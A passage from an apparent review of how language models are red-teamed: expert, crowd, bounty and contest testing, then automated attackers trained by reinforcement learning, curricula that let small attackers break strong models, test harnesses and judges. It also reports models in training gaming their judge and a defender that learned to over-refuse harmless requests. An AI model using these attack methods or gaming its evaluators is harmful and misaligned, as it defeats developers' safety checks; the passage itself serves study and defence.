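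Testers then need access to the model, and Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to give it. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the developer may have changed the model by the time the results arrive. The released product has every safeguard in place, including monitoring and account bans, but the public can already use it. Versions in between have some safeguards and some of both drawbacks. The means of access also affects what testers find. A programming interface lets them send requests in bulk, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see.

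OpenAI often lets testers choose what to explore when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, and sets topics and threat models when it wants to check known ones. In the six exercises they studied, Feffer and colleagues found that vague instructions avoid steering testers towards what the developer already expects, but can produce findings with little bearing on real use. Either way, testers record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why.

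### Rating what the testers found

Scale combines its two scores into a severity rating. A working scanner is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target. Graders rate the whole conversation because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester. Unnecessary refusals count as failures too. To detect them, Scale's testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises.

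In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. An open-weight model, which anybody can download, did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer produced violations on fewer than 16%, and the two best did so on fewer than 1%.

This test was simpler than the one Scale recommends. Each prompt was a single message from a fixed set, and a language model classified each answer as a violation or not. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, which is how attackers use it, and having security experts judge what it built. The gap between 44% and 1% is probably too large for classification errors to explain, but the result doesn't cover attackers who keep rewording a refused request.

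Oathout and colleagues also use the result to argue against blanket refusals. They say that if a leading model won't explain how a port scanner works, a developer loses help and an attacker turns to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for anything the open models can already do, but less so for help that only the strongest closed models can give, since a refusal may then leave the attacker with no alternative.

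### From a finding to a fix

After a tester reports a model's behavior, the developer still has to decide what the model should have done. At OpenAI, staff first work out whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they have to write one or change what they want from the model. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI treated this partly as a fraud risk and partly as a defect, since the assistant was supposed to keep to a preset voice. It built safeguards and tests to detect departures from that voice.

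Human testers' findings can also be turned into automated tests, which are cheaper to repeat. After testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts like some of theirs. OpenAI then used the enlarged set to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused the bad prompts or rewrote them sufficiently.

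Microsoft's red team finds and reports weaknesses, and the product teams, which have the staff for it, repair them. The company put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". They prefer these to a single round of testing because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

The retest should cover the whole product, because some serious faults lie outside the model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated component, through which a specially made file could reach the company's internal systems. Asking the model harmful questions would not have revealed this fault. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

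### Paying a crowd

Specialthe testers are expensive and scarce. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to do without them. The company recruited 324 US workers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 38,961 attacks. Researchers had paid crowds to provoke chatbots before, but a similar public collection held only about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models. Anthropic published all the attacks, and the study became a standard reference for later crowd work.

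The workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" in an open conversation on topics they chose. At each turn the assistant gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to catch a bad answer, and their choices became training data for a model Anthropic built to score how harmless an answer is. At the end of each conversation, usually after no more than four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

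Without knowing which, each worker was talking to one of four kinds of assistant:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation to imitate;
- a "prompted" model with 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a "rejection sampling" system, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that the scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a process that adjusts a model towards answers that the scoring model rates highly.

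Each kind came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the other three kinds. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, though Ganguli and colleagues note that they tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

When people tried to provoke it, the prompted model was not significantly harder to attack than the plain one. Anthropic's earlier static tests had suggested that the sample conversations in the prompt were an effective safety measure.

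The good results for the other two methods need more caution. Ganguli and colleagues based these comparisons on the scoring model's ratings, and both methods work by seeking high ratings from such a model, so a system can do well partly by suiting the scorer. The scorer had also learned from the same crowd's attacks on the prompted model, so the workers were attacking systems already prepared for people like them. The study shows that training on a crowd's attacks helps against that crowd, but it is much weaker evidence that such training helps against a patient specialist.

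About 50 of the crowd workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a few people. Feffer and colleagues observe that some workers with limited time repeatedly targeted whichever kind of harm was easiest to provoke and avoided harder ones.

### Paying only for success

A bounty offers money for a particular kind of failure, which draws people who think they can find one. Anthropic used a bounty to test an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters on requests and answers described in the first section. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the company invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, through the bug-bounty firm HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological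 or nuclear weapons, and the company paid them according to how many answers they got.

The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. No one got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers with about the same detail as an unguarded model's. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it turned out that a programming error in the system around the output filter had let participants receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer.

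Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they think an amateur would need reliable help at nearly every step of making a weapon. On that view, six detailed answers out of ten would not be enough for an amateur. They are still a good deal of dangerous information, and someone who already has part of the knowledge might need only one or two of them.

The tested system was also a prototype that refused many harmless requests, and a filter that blocks more is harder to get past. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the classifiers to the public. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. For the successor system, Anthropic used both HackerOne's testers and outside organisations. Cunningham and colleagues list the British and American government institutes for AI testing and the research group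 FAR.AI among those that attacked various versions.

### Competitions open to anyone

The security company Gray Swan has run public contests since September 2024 on a platform called the Arena, and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the contest it held from 16 to 27 November 2026 produced these totals:

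| | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 4,508 |
| Participants who broke at least one model | 1,179 |
| Attempts (messages sent) | 5.7 million |
| Successful breaks | 157,308 |
| Breaks per attempt | 2.8% |
| Lowest rate among 24 models | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Highest rate among 24 models | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

About one message in 36 worked, but about one participant in four succeeded at least once. Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times, which suggests that many of them found something that worked and reused it on other goals or models. The 157,308 breaks could therefore represent a much smaller number of distinct weaknesses for a developer to repair.

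The comparison between models is more useful. The same pool of attackers, competing for the same prizes, broke the most resistant model about once in 330 messages and the least resistant about once in nine. The most resistant model isn't necessarily secure. If the messages had been divided equally among the contest's 26 models, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 650 breaks. Each message counts as an attempt, so an attack that succeeds on its 20th message is recorded as one success and 19 failures. The rate therefore can't be compared directly with figures for the share of goals achieved.

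Contest rules affect what participants look for. A leaderboard based on the number of breaks rewards reusing a good technique, while a prize for the first break of a given model rewards speed. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan used both kinds of prize and required an attack to succeed in several test cases, which excluded attacks that worked only once by luck. About 7% of submissions passed. Participants don't have to use their best ideas, though, and may save a very strong technique for a larger prize.

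The people who enter are changing too. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Fortune that clever participants in the first contest could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says that models have since become substantially more robust (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contests have also moved towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, which take more technical skill to attack. As a result, fewer people are both able and willing to take part. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract newcomers.

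This complicates comparisons between years, because break rates may fall when models improve or when the strongest attackers stay away. Developers who want particular people can use Gray Swan's private contests, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. These contests solve the recruitment problem, but outsiders learn less from the results.

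### Depth, breadth and who is left out

The three approaches differ most in how long people spend and how well they can judge an answer. In two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, experts worked for six or seven months before the model's release. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events had 30 to 50 minutes per task. In that time, a crowd can show which failures are common and easy to cause across many subjects. But if a crowd gets no serious help with a biological weapon, that is hardly evidence that the model can't give it, because few members would know how to ask or could tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one.

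Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that language models used as automated judges could recognise hate speech or sexual content well enough, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team had to call in specialists. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because human judges will need to know more as models become more knowledgeable. Experts have blind spots too, since they tend to look for what worries their own profession, and the developer usually decides which professions to invite.

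Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises combined a large crowd with plenty of time and open instructions, an approach that would need experts to assess the answers. Gray Swan's contests come fairly close. In November 2026, participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each over 12 days. But participants still focus on the harms that carry prizes, so harms without prizes get little attention.

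Language is a more obvious gap. All of Anthropic's 2022 crowd lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 82% were white and none was under 25. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though the later training that teaches a model to refuse was only in English. All four languages are widely spoken and have plenty of text online. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that smaller languages need further study, and that translating the same questions wouldn't be enough because what counts as harmful varies between political and cultural settings. An American tester might have no reason to try a remark that seems harmless in the United States but is incitement elsewhere.

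Microsoft responded with the External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). The alliance consists of gifts to 18 university research groups on six continents and a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and technical fields who can join Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft now describes outside expertise as essential in many cases, whereas companies once treated it as an extra.

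The gifts are modest. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) gives the same figure for its own group. If all 18 groups received that much, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft attaches no conditions to the money. This protects the groups' independence, but it also means that they don't have to test Microsoft products and Microsoft doesn't have to act on their findings. The specialist network is more likely to affect products directly.

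### Working conditions

Testers try to produce material most people would avoid, and then have to read it closely enough to grade it. Ahmad and colleagues warn of lost productivity and psychological harm, especially for members of marginalised groups, who may have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Microsoft says its testers need to be able to step away from the work when it becomes too much.

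Anthropic took advice from content-moderation professionals before its 2022 study. It warned workers about what they might see and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, workers said they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The feedback may underrepresent people who found the work upsetting, because they could stop, and those who stayed had the most opportunity to give feedback. The findings also may not apply to employees who grade violent or sexual content full time and can't choose the subject.

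Pay varies with the design of the exercise. Mechanical Turk workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, in line with California's minimum wage at the time. In a bounty that pays by results, a skilled person can work for weeks and earn nothing. This keeps the developer's costs down and favours people who can afford to risk working unpaid.

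Besides money, expert testers may get early access to an unreleased model. Many are researchers or have business interests of their own, so this access can give them an advantage over competitors. Ahmad and colleagues list this advantage among the problems of external red teaming. Early access could also make testers reluctant to criticise a company that might not invite them back, although Ahmad and colleagues don't make this point.

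### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues based their charge of "security theater" on the lack of agreement about what red teaming should cover, how teams should carry it out and judge the results, and what should follow. As part of their evidence, they examined six exercises. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers published examples of the behaviour in only three cases and never gave the full cost of the exercise. It was often impossible to tell whether they had fixed the problems. Without such details, Feffer and colleagues argue, red teaming can become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company mentions the testing as reassurance but doesn't say what it found. An internal team has a conflict of interest if it recommends blocking a release, and an external team usually has no power to block one.

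They also criticize what researchers choose to test. Of the 104 research papers in their survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that they consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private data. They suspect that the first kind of harm gets too much attention at the expense of the second.

Feffer and colleagues had only public information, and they say companies may do effective red teaming in private. They found that in all six exercises, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want companies to use it alongside audits and other kinds of evaluation.

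OpenAI and Microsoft have largely accepted this point. Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism when they write that red teaming alone "is not a panacea". Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and offer their case studies partly in response. They add that no amount of testing can make a system completely secure, and that the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Both groups also defend human testing, arguing that a benchmark can measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined.

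The companies' best evidence that red teaming is more than a show is that some findings changed a product. Testers of DALL-E 2 found that they could get round its ban on sexual images by describing things that merely looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing it. But the two papers mostly contain examples that their authors picked. Of Microsoft's five case studies, only the one about the video application describes a repair, and neither paper gives a case in which testers' findings stopped a release.

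Some reporting has improved. The paper on Anthropic's bounty gives the number of people invited, the estimated hours, the top prize and the standard for success, which is much of what Feffer and colleagues asked for. Gray Swan publishes break rates for named models, but it also works for leading developers, and Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the $300,000 contest it launched in October 2026. Less has changed about who decides when a result requires action. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers, in effect conceding that a developer shouldn't make that decision alone.

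## Automated red teaming: how machines search for failures

Expert testers are expensive, and crowds tend to find whatever is easiest to provoke, so developers also use programs to search for failures. Nearly all of these programs propose attacks, send them to the target model, score its answers, and use the scores to decide what to try next.

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether anyone could get its booking assistant to reveal a confidential list of discounts. A program writes 100 messages to the assistant, and a judge, usually another language model, rates each answer by how much of the list it gives away. The program keeps the ten most successful messages, writes 100 new ones based on them, and repeats the process until the assistant reveals the list or the budget runs out.

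The main types of method differ in what they keep from one round to the next. A language model that writes attacks from a fixed instruction keeps nothing and relies on producing many attacks. A mutation search keeps the messages that did best. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely.

Feedback helps an attacking model even without training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an attacking model at OpenAI to use the same number of queries. The model either made each attempt independently or could read the target's reaction to each attempt before writing the next. It broke more of the test cases when it could read the reactions, especially when the number of queries was large.

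### One model writing tests for another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions and put each one to the chatbot. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, then classified the replies. It flagged 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive, without anyone having written a question by hand.

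They then tried to make the questions harder. Showing the attacker a few questions that had worked raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied. Further training on the successful questions raised the share by a similar amount but reduced the variety. Reinforcement learning had by far the largest effect, drawing offensive replies to more than 40% of questions. However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept generating one kind of question that worked. The 40% rate therefore mostly reflected a single weakness, while the 3.7% rate came from a much broader set of questions.

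Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and penalised the attacker for drifting too far from the original Gopher. The 40% came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied, and about as good at provoking the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning, so the machine found more cases where an inoffensive question gets an offensive reply.

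With other instructions and detectors, the same loop found the chatbot reciting private training data, giving out a real hospital's phone number as its own, and discussing some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

### Mutation and selection

A mutation search starts with a pool of seed attacks, often written by people. In each round, the program changes some of them, tests the results and keeps the best. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use four kinds of change: to the attack's wording, sentence structure, surrounding context and force. They instruct a language model to make these changes while preserving the original intent.

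If the program selected only for success, the pool would soon fill with near-copies of one message. Wei and colleagues therefore look for the set of attacks with the highest total score that meets three conditions. The set can't exceed a maximum size, its members must differ by a minimum amount, and it must cover enough of six categories of failure, such as data theft and misuse of tools. They define coverage as the share of categories in which at least one attack scores above a threshold. A search that found only ways to make a model misuse its tools, even 200 of them, would cover one category in six and fail the third condition, however high its total score.

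Another design keeps an archive with one slot for each kind of attack. A new attack competes only with the one already in its slot, so the best attack of an unusual kind survives even if common kinds work better. However, somebody has to define the slots in advance. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also points out that an earlier archive method needed human-written attacks to start from, whereas reinforcement learning can begin without any.

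### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The repetition that Perez and colleagues saw follows from how the reward works. Suppose an attacking model has two tricks, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. It succeeds 55% of the time if it uses them equally often, and 60% if it uses only the first. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes the model to stop using the second trick, although the developer would want to learn about both.

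Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI's answer, which splits the job in two. First, a language model writes thousands of varied goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the answer explains how to launder money. Then the attacking model trains on these goals. It makes several attempts at each one, sees its earlier attempts, and receives this reward:

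R = R(success) × R(example) × R(diversity) × R(length)

The first term is the judge's score. The second applies only to the first attempt and is higher the closer the attack stays to a sample attack supplied with the goal, which keeps attacks on different goals apart. The third applies to later attempts:

R(diversity) = 1 − the similarity between the new attack and the most similar earlier attempt

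To calculate similarity, a program turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts the part that reflects the goal. The remainder mostly reflects style and tactics, so the attacker gains little by changing only the subject. The last term penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different by padding them with irrelevant text.

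The terms are multiplied so that the attacker can't make up for failing at one by excelling at another. Ignoring length and some rescaling, a later attempt with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one earns 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. A less reliable but more original attempt, with a success score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4, earns 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is eight times as much.

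Beutel and colleagues tested several versions on GPT-4 Turbo. Style diversity here is a score on which higher values mean more varied tactics.

| Attacker in the jailbreak test | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model without training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Varied goals and sample attacks | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attempts and the style-diversity reward | 79% | 0.48 |

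The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower and its style diversity almost ten times as high, though results varied considerably between training runs. These success rates come from OpenAI's general detector of harmful content. Judged by whether they achieved their assigned goals, the multi-attempt attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. They had learned to get harmful content from the model, but rarely the content they were assigned to get. This didn't happen in a second experiment, on prompt injection, which measured success only by whether an attack achieved its assigned goal. There the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model.

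Measuring diversity is difficult. A rival method that penalised attacks for resembling earlier ones scored higher on diversity than the plain reward, but Beutel and colleagues thought its attacks looked fairly uniform. *DiveR-CT* reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on.

### Training attacker and defender together

In the methods described so far, the target stays the same while the attacker improves. A developer can also train both at once, so that each has to keep adapting to the other. In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements.

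They first trained attackers against a fixed target, GPT-4.1, and tested them on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Before training, the larger attacker, which had 14 billion parameters, met 33% of the goals with a single message and 60% when it could send up to five messages and react to the answers. Training raised these rates to 79.5% and 91%, narrowing the gap between them from 27 percentage points to 11.5. The trained multi-message attacker also met between 82% and 93% of goals against three small open models it had never encountered.

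Removing an attacker model's own safety training was not enough to make it effective, because it still had to learn the target's weaknesses. A version of the same 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed achieved 25.5% of the goals with one message and 55% with several, slightly worse than the ordinary model.

For the joint training, the researchers chose a defender with 7 billion parameters and updated the two models in turn, ten steps at a time. Half of the defender's training requests were harmless, and the researchers rewarded it for answering these helpfully because it could otherwise have learned to refuse everything. They also gave the attacker a head start. When both models began untrained, the defender soon dominated, because fending off weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

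| Defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| Successful attacks, jailbreaks collected from the internet | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 73.5% | 73.3% |

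The defender became much safer on three of the four lists and kept its general knowledge, but it also refused far more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A smaller attacker produced a defender that refused only 4.4% of these harmless requests but resisted attacks somewhat less well, so the first defender may have gained part of its extra safety by refusing too much.

The defender improved least on jailbreaks from the internet. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is because their attacker had again settled on a narrow approach, nearly always presenting the harmful request as research for a novel, so the defender had little practice with anything else. Rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording cut its success rate from 84% to 73% and mostly changed superficial features of the attacks. A second remedy made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the reward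 has to measure variety of strategy directly, as Beutel and colleagues tried to do.

These results come from one joint training run for each attacker. The defenders were trained only against single-message attacks, although the multi-turn attackers were stronger. The safety tests are also static, so they don't show how the defender would do against a new attacker trained to beat it.

OpenAI addressed this narrowness by training its attacker, GPT-Red, against many defenders at once. In early runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker fall back on one class of attack. When they trained it against nine different models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, a sign that it was targeting each model's particular weaknesses. GPT-Red trains mainly on prompt injection. It is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, as a realistic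 attacker might, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks these rules.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. In a rerun of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. None of the attacks that people had written for the original contest worked against the model, though a grading error caused one to be reported as a success.

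### Weak targets as practice

Two months later, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Penn State and Purdue showed in *Climbing the Hill* that a much smaller attacker could still break models in the GPT-5.6 family. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompt injections for AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases. When they trained it directly against either of two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, it never succeeded and so learned nothing.

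The cause is that this kind of reinforcement learning has the attacker write a group of K attacks on the same test case, then favours those that did better than the group's average. If all the attacks fail or all succeed, none beats the average and the attacker model doesn't change. When each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. With groups of eight and a 10% success rate, 57% of groups contain both. With a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 does.

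An obvious solution is to begin with an easier target, but that worked only when the steps between targets were small enough:

| Final target | Targets in training | Test cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna only | 0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra only | 0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

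An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini became good at beating GPT-4o-mini but remained almost useless against Luna. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the attacker before each stage and moving to the hardest target it can sometimes beat.

An attacker's success carried over to other models much better when it had trained on a strong target. Without further training, the attacker trained on Terra broke between 22% and 95% of test cases on six models it had not trained against. Before training, it had scored zero on five of the six and 0.2% on the other. A developer who tested with the untrained attacker would have seen almost no successful attacks because the attacker was weak, and would have learned little about how well the models resist attack.

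The 45% for Terra and OpenAI's figure of under 4% are not directly comparable. They come from different benchmarks, and Yin and colleagues ran Terra at a lower reasoning setting. Their figure also allows ten attempts, while OpenAI's is an average over attempts. On single attempts, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Terra 18.3% of the time. Still, training against one very strong attacker evidently didn't protect the GPT-5.6 family from a small attacker with different training.

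### Test harnesses and open tools

Most organisations don't train their own attackers. They use a test harness, software that stores attacks, sends them to a model, records the answers and applies a judge. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, October 2026) gives an unusually full account of a harness in use. It describes tests of IBM's LLMON, a defence that marks which parts of a prompt are instructions and which are data, and trains the model to act on an instruction only when the prompt explicitly calls for it.

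IBM's security team attacked the defended models with a harness called ARES. It applied eight strategies to 808 seed prompts from five datasets, ranging from simply asking to disguising where an instruction begins, and produced about 15,000 attack prompts, or roughly 19 per seed. In the most advanced strategy, one language model conversed with the target for up to 20 turns, basing each message on the previous answers, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

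On two published benchmarks for prompt injection, LLMON had reduced the attack success rate to between 0.02% and 5.6%. Rates were higher in the harness, where injected instructions succeeded in 15% of attacks on the smaller defended model and 20% on the larger one, compared with 97% and 99% without the defence. When the harmful instruction came from the user, 63% to 67% of attacks still worked, and in long conversations 63% to 72% did. Shbita and colleagues had expected this, because a defence that separates the user's instructions from other people's data can't help when the user is the attacker. A single average over all 15,000 prompts would have hidden the difference between attack types. Apart from the long conversations, the test was mostly static.

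The free tool garak mainly runs prepared tests. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe, usually with one to five probes each. Each probe specifies the prompts to send and how to evaluate the answers, using keywords or a trained detector. According to *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), garak's reports include every prompt, answer and verdict, which makes it easy to repeat a test after a fix.

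Microsoft's PyRIT leaves more to language models. One model writes the attacks, another scores the answers, and the user can rewrite the instructions for both. PyRIT also offers a way to check the scoring model. This flexibility suits new risks and long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT to run the exchanges between their attacker and defender. But the quality of the test depends on the models and instructions the user chooses.

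Neither tool can certify that a model is safe. Derczynski and colleagues (2024) write in *garak* that nobody can know all of a model's weaknesses, and that they designed the tool to support human assessment. They also warn that its detectors may need adjusting for each new model, because the wording of failures varies between models. All the probes were in English when the paper was written. Garak also doesn't look for faults in the system around a model, such as poor access controls, so it would have missed the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found.

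### What the judge can't see

All of these methods depend on the judge. If the judge can't detect some kind of failure, an attacker in training gets no reward for causing it and learns to use other attacks. Perez and colleagues considered these misses worse than false alarms, because people or a second classifier can filter out false alarms later but never see the missed failures.

The models in training may also exploit the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes wrote the harmful answer itself instead of getting the target to write it, so they gave it no reward when its messages looked like answers. They also penalised the defender for suddenly switching out of English, because this might have confused the judge. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation. Each fix required the researchers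 to anticipate or notice the loophole.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes running two judges on the same answers to find the types of attack on which they disagree, and verifying those verdicts before reporting a rate. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena for matches between attacking and defending models, uses a judge only when a simple text match can't decide the result. A text match is enough when the test specifies in advance what would prove success, such as a planted password. Text matching works well for leaked secrets but not for harmful advice, which can take many forms.

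### People and machines compared

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared people who typed their attacks with people who used programs to send them. The data come from Crucible, a free practice site run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, which typically required getting a model to reveal a secret string of characters.

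The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 cases that involved any automation, and in 47.6% of the others. The rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual sessions. Mulla and colleagues recommend the mixture, with people devising strategies and programs trying variations, but their figures don't show that it works better than automation alone.

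Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled, and perhaps more determined, than those who couldn't. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones, so the study partly compares many tries with few. The researchers also used volume to label sessions, counting those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They used classifiers and language models for less obvious cases. However, they believe that people were more likely to automate hard challenges, which would have lowered the success rate for automation.

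The advantage of automation depended heavily on the task. In a challenge called "turtle", the success rate was 8% for manual work and 75% with automation. In "librarian", manual work did better, with 41% against 25%. Only about four people automated each of these challenges, so the individual percentages mean little, but the paper's examples suggest why tasks differ. One program extracted a hidden table from a database on its 614th attempt, after trying small variations that a person would probably have abandoned much earlier. In another challenge, someone working by hand succeeded on the 12th attempt by thinking of a different way to present the request.

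Mulla and colleagues also report that successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated work. The comparison is weak evidence of which method is faster, since few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in a minute or two. The breakdown by task is no more reliable, because the paper gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for one challenge even though its main table shows no manual solutions for it.

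Crucible suits automation because users can make many attempts and the site can check automatically whether they have found the secret. But a commercial service might close an account long before its 614th suspicious request. A program testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon also can't simply check for a secret string, so an expert may have to read the answers.

OpenAI's comparison is more recent and uses a much stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the 2025 contest, removed the attacks that people had written, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and better when it could test its attacks first, but GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not, and in this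 test people had supplied the scenarios.

Training GPT-Red also took a lot of computation, about as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The academic and Microsoft attackers needed far less. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each experiment on one machine with four graphics processors, plus queries to a commercial model. Small test teams can therefore train attackers, but so can criminals, so a developer can't assume that only a large laboratory could mount such an attack.

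*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers instead of replacing them, partly because the field has no standard definition of a successful red-teaming exercise. A program needs such a definition before it can start, as a goal and a way to score it. The program that tests the travel company's assistant for leaked discounts would not report that the assistant gives travellers wrong advice about visas unless somebody had made that a goal too.

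## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt

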